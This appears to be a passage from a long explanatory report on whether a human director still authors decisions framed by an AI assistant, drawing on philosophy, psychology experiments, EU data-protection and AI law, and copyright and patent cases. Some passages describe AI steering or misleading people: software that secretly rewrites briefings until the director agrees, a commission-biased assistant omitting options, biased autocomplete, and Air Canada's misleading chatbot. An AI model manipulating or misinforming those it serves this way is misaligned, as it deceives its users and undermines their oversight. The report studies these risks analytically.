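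Whether the assistant also gets 1/2 depends on the order of events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but his degree of responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1/2. If the director had settled on the merger before she opened the briefing, she is like Suzy. If she first read about it there and found that it suited her, the assistant has a better claim to 1/2. A dated note from before she opened the briefing would show which happened, but counting outcomes could not. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition, so it measures her causal part in the merger and not whether the merger served her goals.

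A more famous puzzle comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose test of second-order desires counted Helen's goal as her own. His *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his story, as *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells it, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wanted, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought Jones was just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise.

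In a hospital version, the supplier wants the merger, and its software monitors what the director types. If she turned against the merger, the software would rewrite the briefing until she supported it. She never turns against it, so the software never intervenes. Replacing her would not change the outcome, because the software would persuade any director who opposed the merger. The swap test therefore implies that she contributed nothing, even though she chose the merger because of what she knew about the ward.

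Philosophers still dispute what Frankfurt showed. One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide differently. Jones can give that sign or not, so he still has a slight alternative. At the hospital, the sign might be a typed question from the director about the laboratory, recorded in a log. A critic in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* thinks that somebody who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise has no reason to abandon it after hearing Frankfurt's story.

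Authorship is easier to settle here than responsibility, because it concerns where the decision came from, and Black added nothing to it. The director is the author of the merger, although, like Carol, she is subject to someone who could interfere at will. This offers suppliers little reassurance, because Frankfurt's verdict depends on Black never intervening, and an assistant that defines the problem and drafts four plans has already intervened.

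### Defending the choice against a missing option

The swap test measures only outcomes and leaves out the director's thinking. Three other tests assess her judgment more directly, but they are proposals rather than established instruments.

In the reasons test, an independent person works out a plausible plan that the briefing left out, such as asking the funder for a second year. The director is told its costs and likely effects and has to defend the merger against it without the assistant's help. She could easily defend the merger against closing the ward, but against asking for a second year, her only reason may be the briefing's own premise that the hospital must close the gap within twelve months.

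The test is designed to detect a problem that Walton (2026) illustrates with a recruiter in *The Decision No One Authored*. The recruiter's firm uses software that ranks job applicants by how closely they match past "high performers". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But she has never asked whether "high performer" captures what the firm should want, so Walton says she has control without authorship. A recruiter like this could explain why one candidate ranked above another, but not why the ranking used that measure. The recruiter is a thought experiment, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Walton runs a company that builds AI systems.

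The reasons test favours people who talk well. A fluent director can invent a justification, and one who has read the assistant's arguments can repeat them. An experienced nurse may be right that a ward can't lose two staff but be unable to explain how she knows. It helps to ask what would have made the director choose the other plan. If she says she would have asked for more time had the funder's interest charge been below £100,000, she is weighing the plans. If nothing could have changed her mind, she may only be defending a decision she signed.

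She might also hear about the second year of funding and switch to it at once. That would show that her first choice depended on that option being missing from the menu, and that she judges well when she has the relevant information.

### Telling her how the assistant prepared the briefing

The disclosure test applies John Christman's condition, that a person would not reject a preference on learning its history, to a single decision. Before the merger goes ahead, the director learns which objective the assistant used, which plans it dropped, why it ranked the others as it did and whether anyone paid for a place on the list. She then says whether she would still choose the merger. The test can catch influences she could not find by reading the briefing, such as the laboratory company's commission.

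Her answer may be unreliable. She may insist that she would choose the merger again because she has already announced it, or disown a good decision because she is embarrassed to have relied on software. Comparing groups avoids some of this problem. Suppose 100 directors read the same briefing, and 50 of them also read a page on how the assistant prepared it. If 30 of the 50 who didn't see the page choose the merger, and only 18 of the 50 who did, then keeping the method hidden affected roughly a quarter of the choices. The comparison can't show which directors it affected.

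If the two groups choose alike, the preparation may have made no difference, or it may work just as well on people who know about it, as the biased autocomplete did. Someone other than the assistant would also have to write the page.

### Planting bad proposals

Suppose a director with veto power has approved 200 proposals in a row. Her records would look the same whether she was rubber-stamping the proposals or all 200 were good.

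The refusal test distinguishes between these by including some deliberately bad proposals. Over a year, the board mixes 20 bad plans with 80 ordinary ones. One bad plan has costs that don't add up, another breaks a rule she set, and a third is worse than the plan beside it in every respect. Somebody stops the bad plans before anyone carries them out. If she rejects or rewrites 14 of the 20 bad plans and 8 of the 80 ordinary ones, she is telling them apart. If she rejects 14 of the bad ones and 56 of the ordinary ones, she rejects 70% of each kind, so her refusals show no judgment.

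Shaw and Nave's experiments with a secretly faulty chatbot worked much like this, and their participants mostly failed. A director who knows about the test may be more careful than usual, though that could be a good reason to keep running it. A more serious weakness is that she can pass by catching errors in the plans she sees, and could reject all 20 without wondering why every plan runs for twelve months.

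More refusals aren't always better either. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how much of a person's choice remained open once the machine had given its answer. Sixty students played quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light gave a machine's opinion. For some students the difference in length was easy to see and for others it was hard, and everybody worked with both a good machine and a poorer one. If X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's signal, the person's share is

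H(X | Y) / H(X),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The top line is how unpredictable the choice still is to somebody who knows the signal. If the light fully determines what the person does, the share is 0%. If the light makes no difference, it is 100%.

| | Share if they had used the machine as well as possible | Share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, poorer machine | 69% | 77% |
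| Weaker student, good machine | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger student, poorer machine | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger student, good machine | 47% | 60% |

The weaker students with the good machine kept nearly four times as large a share of the decision as they should have, because they overestimated how well they could judge by eye. This made their work more their own, but worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light every time.

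The formula gives odd results at the extremes. Someone who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100%, while someone who inspected every item carefully and always agreed with the machine would score 0%. It also treats small departures from the machine's signal as large. If the machine signals red half the time and a person follows it nine times out of ten for each colour, the person's share is 47%, not 10%.

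### Feeling in control

The students' own ratings of how much they had contributed closely matched the measured share. Douer and Meyer repeated the task with 30 more students, and the correlation across all six group averages was 0.94. This supports simply asking the director. But six averages can hide a lot of individual error, and the ratings depended mostly on how good people thought the machine was, and less on what they had contributed. The students also learned after every rectangle whether they had been right, whereas the director can judge by little except how competent the briefing looks.

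Psychologists study the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They often measure it indirectly, through people's tendency to underestimate the time between a deliberate action and an event it causes. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this effect in a simple game with 50 players. A player pressed an arrow key, a computer voice repeated "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In another version, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

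People underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice, but not the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. By this measure, they felt they had caused the computer's reply but not what followed from it. When asked outright, they mostly said they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and that they hadn't when the computer had. Their considered judgment was a better guide than their immediate feeling, so Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility.

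But the game had only two directions, and the players could see both. The director picked her plan deliberately, so she too would judge that she had caused the outcome, and her judgment would not reflect the plans she never saw.

People can feel in control of things they don't control. In an earlier experiment that Didion and colleagues describe, an experimenter stood behind each participant and reached through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants reported some control over these arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance. A briefing that recommends a plan just before the director picks one is a loose parallel. In another study, people working with a computer said they had caused an outcome when the researchers told them they had.

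People can also feel less agency than they had. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) found that people who replied to emails by answering an AI's questions felt less agency and control than people who wrote unaided or prompted the AI themselves. They still supplied the answers, so they may have been reacting to who was leading the exchange. People's public claims can also differ from what they feel. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites research on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people don't feel they own a text the AI wrote but still declare themselves its authors.

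### Writing the question down first

The tests can disagree about the same director. She might do well when somebody plants bad plans and badly when somebody swaps her assistant, so a supplier could quote one result and a critic the other. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, offer a partial remedy called the Agency Allocation Framework. It asks researchers to commit themselves in advance on five points:

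- which decision they are studying
- who takes part, and who can choose, veto or override
- how the system arranges the options, including defaults and what it leaves invisible
- what will count as evidence, what nobody can observe, and who is accountable for errors
- over what period they will judge the consequences

One example is a pupil who gets stuck while using tutoring software. The pupil can ask for a hint, try again or give up, but the software decides when hints are available. Its logs record every hint but not whether the pupil felt able to refuse one. Frequent hints might mean the pupil is gaming the system, the help is working or the software has made the pupil dependent. The software may look successful over one exercise because pupils finish more problems, but over a year they may get worse at judging when they need help.

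In the hospital case, the first point nearly determines the answer by itself. The director chose among the four plans, but the assistant largely decided how to respond to the £4 million gap. Writing the decision down beforehand stops people from picking whichever description suits them once the results are in, but it doesn't show which description is right.

Borchers and colleagues wrote the framework for education, in a position paper. The tutoring example illustrates the framework but doesn't test it, and they say researchers still need to check whether different people applying it would reach the same conclusions. They also leave open whose agency a system should support.

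### Shared authorship

It may be a mistake to look for one author. Arielli argues in *On Vector Agency* that when people work with generative AI, agency is spread among users, models, designers and the people whose work went into the training data. A user's agency increases as they go from writing a prompt to choosing among outputs, editing them and adjusting the model itself. Arielli draws on Hutchins's 1995 study of flight decks, according to which pilots, instruments, checklists and maps fly an airliner together.

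This describes a budget well, but an assistant whose supplier earns a commission favors certain choices, unlike the instruments in a cockpit. *PeerPen* (2026) studied AI help for people who write supportive messages to others with mental health problems. Participants kept more of their sense of authorship when they supplied what the message should convey and had the final say over how to express it. That sense didn't depend simply on how much of the text they wrote. When the AI wrote most of the reply first, two participants described their own part as proofreading or cleaning up.

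If authorship comes in degrees, the degrees need not add up to 100%. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election has a degree of responsibility of 1. So even if the director has only a small part in the merger decision, the assistant doesn't necessarily have the rest. Arielli thinks an AI system can exercise agency but can't be an author, because authorship requires intention, accountability and the legal capacity to hold rights.

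Arielli draws a comparison with a French dispute over wax figures that the sculptor Daniel Druet made for the artist Maurizio Cattelan. Druet made many artistic choices about anatomy and expression, but the courts held that Cattelan was the sole author because he had conceived the works and given them their meaning. At the hospital, the assistant conceived the merger and framed the problem it was meant to solve. If Arielli is right that software can't be an author, part of that decision may have no author.

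A single percentage for the director's share of authorship would hide differences between the parts of the decision. She authored the decision to keep the ward open and could explain why to anyone. She chose the merger over three other plans, but nobody at the hospital chose the twelve-month limit. To find out which parts are hers, the board could ask her why the ward is staying open and why the savings had to come within a year.

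## How do courts and regulators decide whether a human made the decision?

The hospital's board can accept that the director made some parts of the merger decision and not others. A court usually has to give a single answer, because a loan or patent depends on it. Several areas of law have therefore developed tests for reaching one, though not with cases like the hospital's in mind.

The most direct rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces.

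### Who refused the loan?

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German company at its centre. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

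The supplier of the director's assistant could make the same argument, but the judges rejected it when SCHUFA made it. They held that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The calculation was automatic, and it significantly affected OQ because, as the German court had found, a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Since the score played a determining role, the judges treated producing it as a decision in itself.

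The judges applied the words "solely automated" to the calculation, in which no human took part, and not to what the bank did afterwards. They therefore did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. They thought that treating the score as merely preparatory would let companies get around Article 22. Under their ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with proper safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

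The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If one bank refuses 196 of every 200 applicants with low scores and another refuses 110, the same score would be a decision at the first bank and probably only information at the second. The judges did not specify the refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision.

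Article 22 wouldn't cover the clinic merger, because it protects individuals from decisions about them, and a merger plan doesn't assess any particular person. The article could apply if the assistant ranked 40 clerks by performance and the director dismissed the bottom 12.

The director rejected the assistant's recommendation, so the recommendation did not determine what she did. The SCHUFA reasoning still suggests that the assistant may have made part of the merger decision. A bank almost always refuses an applicant with a low score, but it remains free to decide when the score is good. On that comparison, the assistant decided against asking the funder for a second year by leaving that plan out of the briefing, and the director decided among the plans on the list.

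### A human who only signs

Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a company cannot avoid the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions (Article 22) by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

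Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers said that software had dismissed them, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not shown its staff's part to be much more than symbolic. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The act also allows many more automated decisions than the old rule did, provided there are safeguards.

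People subject to an automated decision can also demand an explanation. In the case behind the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer because an automated check found her credit standing too weak. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Society for Computers and Law. The CJEU ruled that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. It must address her own case, including how different data might have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, as the German site datenschutz notizen explains.

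But if the director's assistant drops a plan, these rules give her no right to know why, because they protect the people a decision is about, not the person who signs it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states left the change out of their first compromise draft. The Council, which represents their governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* doesn't list Article 22 among the amendments. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, so the original wording still applies.

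### The power to overrule

The EU's AI Act tries to secure human judgment in advance. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for a human to decide on. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

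None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Council gave final approval to amendments on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

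The director's case fits Article 14 well because she could override the recommendation and did. But budget planning isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and even a system in a listed field can be exempt from the duties if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. That exemption is in tension with SCHUFA, where the judges refused to treat preparation as harmless. An assistant that drafts options for a human could qualify for the exemption, even though drafting the options may largely determine the outcome.

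Article 14 is closely related to "meaningful human control", a term campaigners and diplomats use in the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that can be traced to a human. They also want humans to set the system's central aims, which the director did not do. But the term has no agreed definition and isn't part of the international law of war, and the United States has criticised it as subjective. A board that adopted it as a test would still have to decide what "meaningful" requires.

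A more damaging criticism is that overseers may be unable to do what such rules expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies do harm because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to a human overseer who isn't correcting it. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they start.

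The experiments on over-reliance support Green's first claim. Biased autocomplete shifted the views of writers even when they had been warned about it, which suggests that a rule relying on awareness may not work well. A weak overseer can still be better than none, since the wildfire players improved slightly on the AI that ruled out most of their moves. Green's proposal handles this better than a blanket rule could, because it makes the agency find out whether its overseers catch errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but an organisation could comply with an overseer who never does so.

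### Who wrote it?

In American copyright law, authorship depends on control over expression, meaning the particular words or images rather than the ideas behind them. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of today's systems enough control to count as authors. It compared prompts to instructions given to an artist, noted that the same prompt can produce many different pictures, and said that repeatedly rewriting a prompt doesn't give the user enough control either. The Office had already refused to register an image that took the artist Jason Allen at least 624 prompts, because he would not disclaim the AI-generated parts. He sued in 2024.

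People can get copyright in what they contribute themselves. In 2023 the US Copyright Office accepted that Kris Kashtanova was the author of a comic book's text and of the selection and arrangement of its pictures, but not of the pictures, which an AI image generator had made. Someone who edits an AI's output creatively can also own the copyright in those edits.

The Office also thought that choosing one of several outputs, without controlling what they contain, is closer to tending a living garden than to splattering paint on a canvas. Of all the legal tests, this one comes closest to what the director did with the four plans, and under it her choice counts for very little. Copyright doesn't protect a plan to merge clinics, since that is an idea, but it could protect the board paper. She had asked for the paper and changed "commence" to "begin", so under the American approach the text would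 have no author. If she had written it and the assistant had corrected her spelling, she would be the author of nearly all of it.

The courts have so far settled only the easiest case. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the author must be human, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a human has to contribute.

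### Who had the idea?

Thaler also named an AI system as an inventor and lost that case in 2022. American patent law requires a human to have *conceived* the invention, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it will work in practice.

In 1994 a federal appeals court applied the test to patents on the HIV drug AZT. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the compound, and government scientists then tested whether it worked against the virus in human cells. The court held that the company's scientists were the only inventors for most of the patents, because they already had the complete idea and the tests only confirmed it.

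In the hospital example, the assistant came up with the merger and the director checked it against what she knew. That puts her in the position of the government scientists. If she had told the assistant that she wanted to merge the clinics at the two sites and how to do it, and the assistant had worked out the savings, she would have conceived the plan.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed how it applies this test to AI. In February 2024 it told examiners to ask whether each named person had made a significant contribution, using the factors that courts apply to joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the factors for joint inventors only where several humans worked together. For one person using AI, it asks only whether that person conceived the invention.

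Treating AI as a tool is simpler, but it makes inventorship harder to settle when the AI supplies the whole idea. If a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and gets a complete, workable one, calling the AI a tool doesn't mean she thought of the molecule first. She may then have no patent, since there is nobody else to name as the inventor. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the question may come up only if somebody challenges the patent later.

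### Answerable without being the author

The same board paper can therefore have no author under copyright law and still be the director's responsibility. If it overstates the savings and the board relies on it, she can't excuse herself by saying that software chose the words. In 2024, Air Canada similarly suggested that its website's chatbot, which had misled a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

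There are good reasons to keep responsibility and authorship apart. If the director could escape blame by showing that she hadn't really made the decision, she would have a reason to read less. If a signature were enough for copyright, one person could claim exclusive rights over thousands of machine-written texts a day. Everyone is free to use an authorless text that has no copyright, whereas patients have nobody to complain to if no one is held responsible for a failed merger. Lawmakers can even assign authorship to suit their purposes. Britain's 1988 copyright act named whoever had made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work with no human author.

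Responsibility generally follows formal authority, even where real authority lies elsewhere, and this can be unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

The SCHUFA judgment reduces that unfairness a little, because it makes the company that produces the score answerable along with the bank. No such rule covers the supplier of the hospital's assistant. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the director alone will have to explain to the board why the savings had to come within twelve months.
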